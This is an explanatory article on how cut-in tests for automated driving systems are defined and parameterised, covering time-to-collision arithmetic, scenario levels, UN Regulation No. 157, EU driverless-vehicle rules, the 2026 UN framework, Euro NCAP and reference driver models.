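# Cut-in tests for automated vehicles and how their test parameters are chosen

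## What a cut-in is and how scenario-based testing works

A cut-in is a manoeuvre in which one vehicle changes lane into the space just ahead of another. It is a standard safety test for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its makers designed the system. In the test, a cutting-in vehicle moves over in front of the automated vehicle, called the test vehicle, and the testers record whether the two collide and, if not, how close they come.

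The result of a cut-in test depends on a few parameters that testers have to choose. A test vehicle that easily avoids a car entering 20 m ahead may hit one entering 8 m ahead, and at some shorter distance no brakes could prevent a collision. The chosen parameters therefore determine how hard the test is and how much a pass shows about the vehicle.

### One cut-in, second by second

A test vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the left lane of a motorway. In the right lane, a car is following a lorry at 25 m/s. The car's rear bumper is 25 m ahead of the test vehicle's front bumper. At second 0 the car starts to drift left at just under 1 m/s, which at first looks no different from wandering within its lane. At second 1 its wheels reach the lane marking and the gap is 20 m. One second later, much of the car is in the left lane, 15 m ahead of the test vehicle. If neither vehicle changes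 speed, they collide at second 5.

Engineers describe the moment at the lane marking with a few quantities:

- The *range* is the gap between the two vehicles, here 20 m.
- The *range rate* is the rate at which the gap changes, here −5 m/s. The same figure without the minus sign is the *closing speed*.
- *Time to collision* (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed: 20 / 5 = 4 s. It is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed.
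- *Time headway* is the gap divided by the test vehicle's own speed: 20 / 30 = 0.67 s.

TTC is defined only while the gap is shrinking. If the car had pulled out at 32 m/s, TTC would be undefined, though the headway would be just as short.

The same numbers determine how hard the test vehicle must brake. If the other car holds its speed, the test vehicle needs a constant deceleration of Δv²/(2R) to eliminate a closing speed Δv within a gap R. If the test vehicle responds one second after the other car reaches the marking, it has 15 m left and needs about 0.8 m/s², which is gentle. If the gap at the marking were 8 m, only 3 m would remain after that second, and the test vehicle would need 4.2 m/s², five times as much.

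Human drivers respond to a similar cue. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) uses data from 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins, in which most drivers began to brake when the other car reached the lane line. They braked earlier in the dangerous cut-ins.

Real cut-ins are less tidy, because the other driver goes on driving. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, replayed one that happened in front of a car of Waymo, the US robotaxi company:

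| Instant | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change begins | 12.0 m | none (other car faster) | undefined |
| Car enters the lane | 7.6 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.5 s |
| Lane change complete, 2.5 s after it began | 5.0 m | 4.4 m/s | 1.1 s |
| 3 s later | 5.5 m | about 0 | over 3 s |

The driver braked after pulling in. By the formula above, the deceleration the Waymo car needed rose from 0.6 m/s² at entry to 1.9 m/s² when the lane change was complete, so measuring it only at entry would have understated the event's severity. The event was also unusual because the gap was already closing at entry. Alhuraish and colleagues extracted 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars on US highways and arterial roads, and in 91.4% of them the gap was not closing at that point.

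### Why test drives alone cannot prove safety

Serious crashes are rare, which makes it hard to test how an automated vehicle handles such events by driving it in traffic and counting crashes. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher.

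Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the fleet needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a single failure. With F set at the human death rate and C at 95%, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

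That is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. A bigger fleet would need fewer years to drive the same number of miles, and verifying a change to the system would take many millions more miles. *How to Define System-Specific Corner Cases for the Type Approval* (Ponn, 2021) cites a similar calculation for Germany by Wachenfeld and Winner, who arrived at about 6.6 billion test kilometres for a system that drives only on motorways.

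The argument is weaker for lesser harms. By the same formula, 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough for the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's calculation with colleagues objected that it ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle beforehand, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This correction is fair, but it doesn't settle where the earlier confidence should come from. Test-track and simulation results are an obvious source.

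*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenario-based testing as deliberately varying the vehicle's operating situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Testers learn nothing from most of a motorway trip, so they can skip the empty straight road and, as Ponn notes, the many cut-ins in which the other car is faster and far ahead. They can then use the time saved to test cases that might be dangerous.

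### From a sentence to a runnable case

Menzel and colleagues distinguished three levels of scenario description, and most later work has kept them. Their example is a car following a lorry round a motorway bend, but a cut-in can be described at the same three levels.

A *functional scenario* describes a traffic situation in words, such as "on a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves over close ahead of the test vehicle". Experts can discuss this description and agree that it belongs in the test programme, but it can't be simulated until "close" is replaced with a number.

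A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. The gap at the lane marking might run from 5 to 60 m, the test vehicle's speed from 60 to 130 km/h, and the other car's sideways speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. Conditions can link the parameters, for instance by requiring the cutting-in vehicle to be slower than the test vehicle. The description may also include an exposure distribution, which records how often each combination occurs in real traffic. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, formally describe a logical scenario as covering the space V₁ × … × Vₙ, where V₁ to Vₙ are the ranges of its n parameters, minus any combinations the conditions exclude.

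A *concrete scenario*, or *case*, is a single point in that space, such as a gap of 20 m, the test vehicle at 30 m/s, the cutting-in vehicle at 25 m/s, and a sideways speed of 0.85 m/s. Testers can run only cases, either on a track or in a computer simulation. Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many cases, so testers have to choose which ones to run. The simplest way is to use a grid, a fixed set of cases that combines evenly spaced values of each parameter. With a step of 5 m, the gap takes twelve values from 5 to 60 m.

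A case specifies what the other vehicle does but not how the test vehicle responds. As *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, the outcome is therefore hypothetical until someone runs the case, and the case becomes a test only when someone adds a pass criterion. The term "concrete scenario" also has more than one meaning. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios specified by trajectories from those specified by attributes. Two engineers can agree on an attribute, such as a gap of 20 m, and still program different paths for the cutting-in vehicle.

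### The order of the decisions

Any published cut-in result depends on a series of decisions, each of which limits the next. A regulator or rating body requires the test. Somebody then sets the pass criterion, which may be "no collision" or may rest on a reference driver model, which simulates a competent and careful driver to show which collisions were avoidable. Engineers choose the parameters that describe the manoeuvre, then the range of each one, then the grid of cases to run. After they run the cases, the results are used to infer how safe the vehicle is on the road. Neurohr and colleagues describe a similar chain, from eliciting scenarios and requirements through deriving, executing and evaluating tests to a safety argument. They also note that the last step often assumes that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in the outcome.

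A recent assessment shows how the early decisions affect the result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through 36 cut-in cases three times each. None of the 108 runs ended in a collision, so the system passed. A second criterion used the lowest time to collision (TTC) to grade the same runs for caution, and rated 98 "ultra-conservative" and two "aggressive". But in those two runs the vehicles already overlapped lengthwise at the start, by 13 cm and 6 cm, so the "aggressive" label may reflect the chosen starting gap as much as how the software drove.

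### Why the cut-in became a standard case

Cut-ins are common. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, searched drone recordings of German motorways, treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the test vehicle, and found 2,992 cut-ins. Each vehicle was filmed over only about 400 m of road, so the recordings cover at most about 44,000 km of driving, or one cut-in every 15 km or less. In 362 of the cut-ins, about one every 120 km, the vehicle cutting in was more than 5% slower than the vehicle behind and the time headway was under 2 s. The frequency depends a good deal on traffic density. In the experiments for *CAN Coach* (2021), on a freeway chosen for its remoteness, drivers met an average of 2.6 cut-ins in nearly an hour.

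Another driver starts the cut-in, so a test vehicle can keep a perfect following distance and still lose it in a second. The test therefore shows how the system reacts to other people's behaviour as well as how well it keeps the rules. The short warning tests perception, prediction and braking together. Two or three numbers roughly describe the event: the gap, the closing speed and perhaps the test vehicle's speed. This makes the test easy to specify and repeat, although de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the choice of parameters noticeably changes which simulated cut-ins end in failure.

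Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, date the shift to scenarios to 2017, the year after the RAND report. Much of the groundwork came from PEGASUS, a German project of carmakers, suppliers, research institutes and the economics ministry. According to the Federal Highway Research Institute, it aimed to establish generally accepted criteria, tools and scenarios for releasing highly automated driving functions. A slide presentation by Form gives the project's central question as "How safe is safe enough", followed by how to verify it. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (2022) gives a requirement of at least 6.62 billion kilometres as the reason for the project's new approach, and lists the close cut-in among the critical situations the method searches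 for. Carmakers and government-backed researchers in Japan took a similar approach and classed the cut-in as a "traffic disturbance", a situation in which another road user's movement forces the test vehicle to respond.

Both lines of work preceded UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 and set the first international rules for an automated lane keeping system (ALKS), a system that does the whole driving task within its lane on a motorway. The regulation's method for telling preventable collisions from unpreventable ones covers three situations: the cut-in; the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another in front of it; and braking by the vehicle ahead. *The ConScenD Dataset* provides cases drawn from the German drone recordings to match the regulation. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* reports that one car manufacturer derived logical scenarios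 from the regulation for its own lane keeping system.

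## Which rules and rating programmes require cut-in tests

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) explicitly requires a cut-in test but lets the authority that approves the vehicle choose the speeds and gaps. European Union rules for driverless vehicles give manufacturers and authorities a shared set of parameters. Governments voted through a wider UN framework in June 2026, but it is not yet in force as a regulation. It relies mostly on the manufacturer's own safety evidence. Consumer rating programmes publish exact test speeds in advance.

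### The duty to avoid cut-in collisions in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 works through type approval. A government authority, or a test organisation acting for it, examines a vehicle that represents the type, and the maker can then sell others built the same way. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, among them the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The parties recognise one another's approvals, so a maker normally needs approval from only one authority.

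Under the 2023 text, which the parties have amended several times since, an active ALKS must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins, paragraph 5.2.5 requires the system to detect the risk and respond. The system must avoid the collision if the other vehicle holds a constant speed below that of the test vehicle, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the TTC as it enters the lane is above a limit that rises with the closing speed.

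Milder cut-ins come under the rules on following distance. At 60 km/h a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead, and above 60 km/h national traffic rules apply. If a cut-in shortens that distance, the system must restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent, and so as an emergency, if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision. In the previous section's worked example, braking at 0.8 m/s² was enough, so an approved system should slow down gently.

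The system must also avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. A situation in which a driver pulls in close and then brakes, as one did in front of a Waymo car in the earlier example, can therefore fall outside both specific duties, because the cutting-in vehicle did not hold its speed and left too little following distance. The general duty still applies. The system must also stay active and must not "unreasonably switch the control strategy" just because the situation lies outside the listed conditions.

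### The track tests and who chooses their values

Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 157 describes the track tests, which the authority or its test organisation must carry out or witness. For the cut-in, the tests must include at least:

- different values of TTC, distance and relative speed, covering both collisions that the system can avoid and collisions that it cannot;
- cutting-in vehicles that hold their speed, accelerate and decelerate;
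- different sideways speeds and sideways accelerations;
- a passenger car and a motorcycle as the cutting-in vehicle, the motorcycle only if a standardised target exists that makes the test safe.

The list does not specify speeds, distances or the number of runs. By changing several parameters at once, an authority could cover every item in three runs, one for each way the other vehicle's speed can develop. Separating the effects of the parameters would take far more runs. With only two values each for distance, closing speed and sideways speed, testing every combination with the three speed profiles and the two kinds of vehicle would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 runs. Both programmes would meet the minimum, but the larger one would reveal much more about the system.

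The manufacturer declares the system's boundaries, such as its speed range, and the authority then chooses combinations of test parameter values within them. The authority must record its choices in the test report so that others can trace and repeat the set-up. It may also add its own tests anywhere in the operational design domain. The drafters presented this freedom as lasting only until the parties agree on "specific test provisions", but the 2023 text still contains it.

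The authority must decide how to grade difficulty. It must include some "difficult" cases, which require braking of 5 m/s² or more, and some in which a collision is unavoidable, where such cases exist. It can use the data sheets in the regulation as guidance. For the unavoidable collisions, the manufacturer may submit documents instead of a physical test if the authority agrees, since these cases only check whether the system keeps trying to avoid the collision.

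The pass criteria, by contrast, come only from the main text and apply to any combination of parameters within the system's working range. A manufacturer therefore knows in advance how the authority will judge a run, but has no fixed list of runs to prepare for. Annex 5 lets the authority choose whether to reveal its values before the test day, so a manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing has to make the system work across the whole range.

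The track tests must include cutting-in vehicles that brake or accelerate, but the specific duty to avoid a collision covers only those that hold their speed. If a test vehicle hits a car that cut in and then braked, the authority can't fail it under the cut-in paragraph alone. It has to apply the general duty and decide whether the collision was preventable, which makes the regulation's annex on reference driver models especially important.

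Under mutual recognition, an authority that runs a handful of easy cut-ins and one that runs fifty near the limit can both issue approvals that the other parties accept. This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer a lenient authority, although the vehicle must meet the same requirements on the road whichever one they choose.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted it to traffic jams. The *UN R157* (2022) entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN vehicle-regulation documents, records the proposal to raise the limit to 130 km/h. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that writes these rules, adopted the proposal in June 2022, and the change took effect on 4 January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place when the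 driver does not take over. The manufacturer declares the system's top speed based on the forward range of its sensors.

This was a large change for cut-ins. If a car pulls out of a queue at 10 km/h, 60 m ahead of a test vehicle travelling at its maximum speed, the closing speed is 50 km/h under the old limit and 120 km/h under the new one. By the formula in the previous section, with no allowance for response time, the deceleration needed rises from 1.6 to 9.3 m/s², about the most a car can manage on a dry road. The cut-in test had never included a list of values, so none had to be added for the higher speeds. The authority has to extend its own choice of cases instead.

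Besides the track tests, approval requires an audit and a drive on public roads. In the audit, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle stays safe in conditions that aren't tested. It may use simulation to support that argument, but not to replace the physical tests. Once the system has passed on the track, the authority takes it onto public roads among drivers who don't know about the test. The authority chooses the route and time of day, and has to include demanding situations such as merging traffic. Other drivers determine the gaps and speeds of cut-ins on that drive, which makes the test more realistic but means the authority can't control how difficult they are.

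### EU rules for driverless vehicles

The EU applies Regulation No. 157 to lane keeping systems and has separate rules for vehicles that need no driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers passenger or goods vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on interpreting the regulation in 2025.

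The regulation sorts traffic scenarios into three types. *Nominal* scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic. *Critical* scenarios include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and *failure* scenarios start with a fault in the vehicle or its driving system. By these definitions, an ordinary cut-in is nominal and a rare, very close one is critical, but the definitions give no numerical boundary between the two.

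Annex III contains the scenarios, their numerical parameters and the assessment procedure. One stated purpose of the regulation is to set "for manufacturers and authorities" the parameters to use in the traffic scenarios, so both work from the same published text and manufacturers can prepare for those parameters. The approval authority or its test organisation carries out the assessment.

UN Regulation No. 157 defines TTC as the simple ratio introduced earlier, but the EU definition also takes the vehicles' paths into account, with one formula for vehicles moving along the same line and another for vehicles whose paths cross. A car halfway through a lane change fits neither case exactly. The same-line formula works once the car is in the lane, but a tester who starts measuring TTC earlier has to decide which path the car will follow.

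Under the overall standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. This standard is looser than a list of collisions, because a shuttle could handle cut-ins slightly worse than a human driver and compensate by being safer in other situations. The scenario requirements guard against that by setting duties for particular situations.

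In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly for automated valet parking. Until then, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year in the EU, under a small-series scheme. The European Commission judged that parking systems were ready for unlimited production and wrote extra safety requirements for them, which entered into force on 24 March.

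Parking systems now have a stricter cut-in requirement than vehicles on the road. As an exception to three points in Annex III, they must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in the vehicle's path. Read literally, this requirement is impossible for any brakes to guarantee at the maximum permitted speed of 30 km/h. If a person steps out 3 m ahead, a car braking at 8 m/s² with no delay still needs 4.3 m to stop. The requirement makes more sense as a limit on speed. The manufacturer sets the system's safety distance and its top speed, at or below 30 km/h, and has to choose values that suit the car park's narrow aisles and blind corners.

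The parking tests divide the work between manufacturer and authority differently from the UN's lane keeping tests. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a published list, according to where its system operates. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios. The closest equivalent to a cut-in is a test in which an object moves from outside the driving path towards the side of the vehicle, "resulting in a high risk of collision". The list gives no speed, distance or TTC for this test, so the manufacturer has to ask the authority how close the object will come.

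### The UN framework adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules were issued as two texts because they fall under two treaties. Like Regulation No. 157, UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, and it takes effect only through each country's own law.

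Both texts put less emphasis on track tests and more on the manufacturer's organisation and evidence. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks, which assessors audit. It must test its product in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system can do the whole driving task safely. It must also keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are on the road. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

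An assessor still runs some tests, which the framework calls confirmatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed explanation of how scenarios are chosen for these tests. The choice depends on the driving function, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the system description and the maker's safety claims. The tests may lie inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and may take place in simulation if the simulator is capable of them.

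Under that approach, a cut-in is tested when it is relevant to the product. If a manufacturer claims that its motorway system copes with lane changes by other drivers, it can expect an assessor to test some. A low-speed shuttle on a closed route may face quite different tests. The regulation does list some behaviours. For example, the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) mention a table in Annex 5 that covers pedestrians, cyclists and animals in similar detail. But a list of behaviours is closer to the functional scenarios of the previous section than to runnable cases, and someone still has to choose the gap and the speeds.

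The manufacturer does much of that work, since it writes the safety case and so supplies most of the material from which the assessor chooses. How much warning the manufacturer gets of the remaining tests is less settled. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed that an assessor who wants more scenarios or variations should tell the manufacturer and request the evidence "under agreed upon protocols". The proposal, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, also describes confirmatory testing as a check that the manufacturer's own results are accurate. On that reading, the manufacturer would know the extra cases and might run them itself. This is cheaper and allows many more cases, but the assessor loses the surprise that an authority has under Regulation No. 157.

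The standard of comparison is also more open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the requirement that a system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. They might combine several methods, and could not assume that any one method was better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore disagree about whether the same cut-in was preventable, and both could defend their position. Regulation No. 157 gives authorities a common starting point by including its own driver models.

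#### Legal status at the end of 2026

Despite the June vote, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant approvals under it. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not bind any party that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

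The global technical regulation has no such date. Under the procedure described in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, once WP.29 has voted for a text, each party to the 1998 agreement should begin the process of writing some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. The June vote therefore does not impose a new cut-in test on US makers. NHTSA is separately collecting comments until July 2027 on topics for its voluntary guidance, including driving competencies and test methods (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

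China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the global draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. These could include fixed test values, which the global text lacks. China has also had a recommended standard for track tests of automated driving functions, GB/T 41798, since 2022.

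Several questions relevant to cut-in tests remain open. The document meant to help authorities apply the framework consistently was still in draft in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption. In October the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. If that mismatch affected collision avoidance, assessors could be left with a requirement but no guidance on how to check it.

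At the same meeting, Japan listed poor reproducibility among the concerns about "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Confirmatory tests rely on repeated runs giving similar results. If the same cut-in can end in a smooth stop one day and a collision the next, the assessor needs to repeat each case many times to confirm the maker's results, which is not possible in a short visit to a test track.

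The Commission has proposed indicators for monitoring vehicles on the road, which would partly make up for the lack of fixed tests. It tried several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US set of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars. It scored each indicator by the area under the curve, which is 1 if the indicator separates crashes from normal driving perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and TTC scored 0.832. Such indicators could reveal that a system lets cut-ins become too close, but only after this has happened in traffic with people on board.

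### Driver assistance, consumer ratings and standards

The rules described so far cover systems that do the driving themselves. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver remains responsible. Its physical tests are in Annex 4. Because the driver is supposed to be watching and can brake, the tester of a cut-in has to consider whether the system leaves the driver enough time and warning to do so, as well as whether the system itself brakes.

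Consumer ratings in Europe began with assisted driving systems. In 2020, Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and publishes the results for buyers, introduced a separate grading for these systems with two cut-in speed pairs. In the first, the test vehicle travels at 50 km/h and the cutting-in vehicle at 10 km/h, a closing speed of 40 km/h. In the second, they travel at 120 and 70 km/h, a closing speed of 50 km/h. If 20 m remained between the cars, the test vehicle would have to brake at 3.1 m/s² in the first test and 4.8 m/s² in the second to avoid a collision, even if it responded at once. Only the slower pair falls within the original 60 km/h limit of Regulation No. 157.

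A rating programme fixes its test points so that cars from different makers face the same cut-ins and can be compared fairly. Publishing the points lets makers check the result and buyers see what a score stands for. But makers then know the test speeds in advance and can tune a system until it brakes well at 50 km/h against a car cutting in at 10 km/h. The score doesn't measure how that system behaves at 80 against 30 km/h, where the closing speed is 10 km/h higher. An authority using Regulation No. 157 can test that pair of speeds without warning, but buyers can't use its results to compare cars unless other authorities choose the same values.

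ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard that draws on the Japanese work mentioned earlier, provides a framework for evaluating automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Its catalogue of traffic disturbances includes the cut-in. Engineers using the standard derive test cases by asking which situations are reasonably foreseeable and which a competent driver could prevent. They have to work out the parameter values themselves for the roads where the system will operate. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a maker only if a regulator, a customer or the maker's own safety case refers to it.

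| Regime | Cut-in requirement | Who chooses the values | What the maker knows beforehand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Track test with a list of variations | Approval authority | The duty and the kinds of variation, but no fixed cases | In force since 2021; up to 130 km/h since 2023 |
| EU 2022/1426, road vehicles | Scenario-based assessment under Annex III | The regulation sets parameters; the authority assesses | The published parameters | In force, amended March 2026 |
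| EU 2026/481, valet parking | Avoid all collisions with road users cutting in | Maker selects scenarios; authority sets pass criteria and can add scenarios | The list of scenarios, without distances or closing speeds | In force since March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Depends on the system's use and its safety case | Maker for its own tests; assessor for confirmatory tests | Its own cases; notice of further ones still under discussion | Not in force; objection period ends January 2027 |
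| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety case and tests in simulation, on track and on roads | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Adopted June 2026; needs national legislation |
| Euro NCAP assisted driving, 2020 | Two speed pairs: 50 against 10 km/h and 120 against 70 km/h | Euro NCAP | The exact speeds | Historical protocol; a consumer rating |
| ISO 34502 | Cut-in in the catalogue of traffic disturbances | The engineers who apply it | Everything, if the maker applies it itself | Voluntary standard since 2022 |

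## Which cut-in collisions a vehicle must avoid

When a vehicle cuts in too closely, no vehicle behind it can stop in time, so a rule on cut-ins has to separate the collisions a system must avoid from those nobody could prevent. In UN Regulation No. 157, a formula in the main text sets a binding limit, and an annex describes two reference driver models that authorities may use as guidance for cases the formula does not cover. The formula and the two models often classify the same cut-in differently.

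### The formula in Regulation No. 157

According to the formula in the United Nations text, the system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the TTC that a vehicle needs if it carries on unchanged for 0.35 s and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s².

To see why, take a vehicle that closes on another at speed v, waits for a time t and then brakes at a constant rate b. During the wait the gap shrinks by vt. Braking away the closing speed takes v/b seconds, and the average closing speed over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2b). The vehicle avoids the collision if the gap R is larger than the sum:

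R > vt + v²/(2b)

TTC is R/v, so dividing both sides by v gives TTC > t + v/(2b). With t = 0.35 s and b = 6 m/s², this is the regulation's formula.

| Closing speed | TTC limit | Gap at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 120 km/h | 3.13 s | 104 m |

The middle two rows are the closing speeds in Euro NCAP's 2020 tests. The last row is the earlier example of a car pulling out of a queue. The gap grows faster than the closing speed because the braking term contains the square of that speed, so no single TTC can be the limit at all closing speeds. With a fixed limit of 1.5 s, the system would not be required to avoid many easy cut-ins at 20 km/h, but would be required to avoid collisions at 120 km/h that it could not prevent.

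Besides requiring the cutting-in vehicle to hold a constant lower speed, the regulation sets two conditions for its sideways movement.

The first sets when testers measure TTC. They measure it when the outside of the cutting-in vehicle's leading front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking, inside the test vehicle's lane. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 0.3 s to get from the marking to this line. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 3.3 m in that time, so measuring at the marking would overstate the gap by almost a quarter of the 14.2 m limit.

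The second condition is that the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before the tyre reaches the line. With the 0.35 s allowed after that, the system has at least 1.07 s between the first visible movement and full braking, and it needs most of that time. If deceleration rises at 12.65 m/s³, the rate in both of the regulation's driver models, the brakes take 0.47 s to reach 6 m/s², which adds about as much distance as waiting another 0.24 s. That leaves only 0.11 s of the 0.35 s for a decision, so a system that waited for the tyre to cross the line before assessing the danger would fail in cut-ins at the limit of the requirement.

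The visibility condition also excludes the quickest lane changes. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, simulated cars 1.9 m wide in lanes 3.5 m wide. Such a car, starting from the middle of its lane, must move about 1.1 m sideways before its tyre reaches the reference line. If it moves sideways at more than about 1.5 m/s, it gets there in under 0.72 s and the specific duty no longer applies, however far ahead the car is. Only the general duty to avoid preventable collisions remains.

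### The dispute of early 2020

Governments and industry argued over where to draw this line in early 2020. A list of filings for the United Nations regulation shows that the carmakers' association OICA and the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA responded in January to a proposal for deceleration thresholds. Two days later, Japan proposed its own thresholds for the cut-in test. In February, Germany, which had drafted test procedures with France, explained the reasons for its cut-in requirement in a presentation, *ALKS* (2020), to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. OICA responded within two days with a paper on avoidance criteria.

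The session report filed with OICA's *ALKS* (2020) lists the terms of the formula among the points still open that week, but does not record the figures that either side wanted. A longer limiting gap excuses the system from more collisions. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 6 would have lengthened the gap by 3.2 m, and each extra 0.1 s of delay would have added 1.4 m.

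OICA also wanted the system to be allowed to change lanes in an emergency, and the United Kingdom agreed. GRVA refused for the time being because the draft had no provisions for such lane changes. The text now includes them, but the formula still accounts only for braking.

Japan presented the driver models to GRVA in the same week, in a draft appendix on critical traffic situations. According to GRVA's *ALKS* (2020), Russia's representative asked how the appendix related to the requirement in the main text, and the European Commission's representative said that the parameters in the two should be consistent. They still differ in the 2023 version. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², while the first driver model brakes at 7.6 m/s² but starts later.

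In September 2020 the industry bodies asked for a clarification of "anticipated TTC" in the cut-in paragraph, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The meaning matters because a system that brakes before the tyre reaches the line changes both the gap and the closing speed there. The cut-in paragraph in the 2023 text doesn't include the word "anticipated" and takes TTC at the reference line.

### Performance model 1

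The first driver model is a simulated person who can only brake. For a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The cutting-in vehicle drifts until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The model treats any smaller movement as ordinary wandering.
2. The simulated driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the lane change.
3. A further 0.75 s passes before the brakes begin to act.
4. If TTC is now below 2 s, braking starts. If it isn't, the driver waits until it is.
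5. Deceleration rises over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Once the two vehicles are fully in line, it can reach 0.85 g.

If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the case is preventable and the automated system is expected to avoid it too. The values assume a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1.

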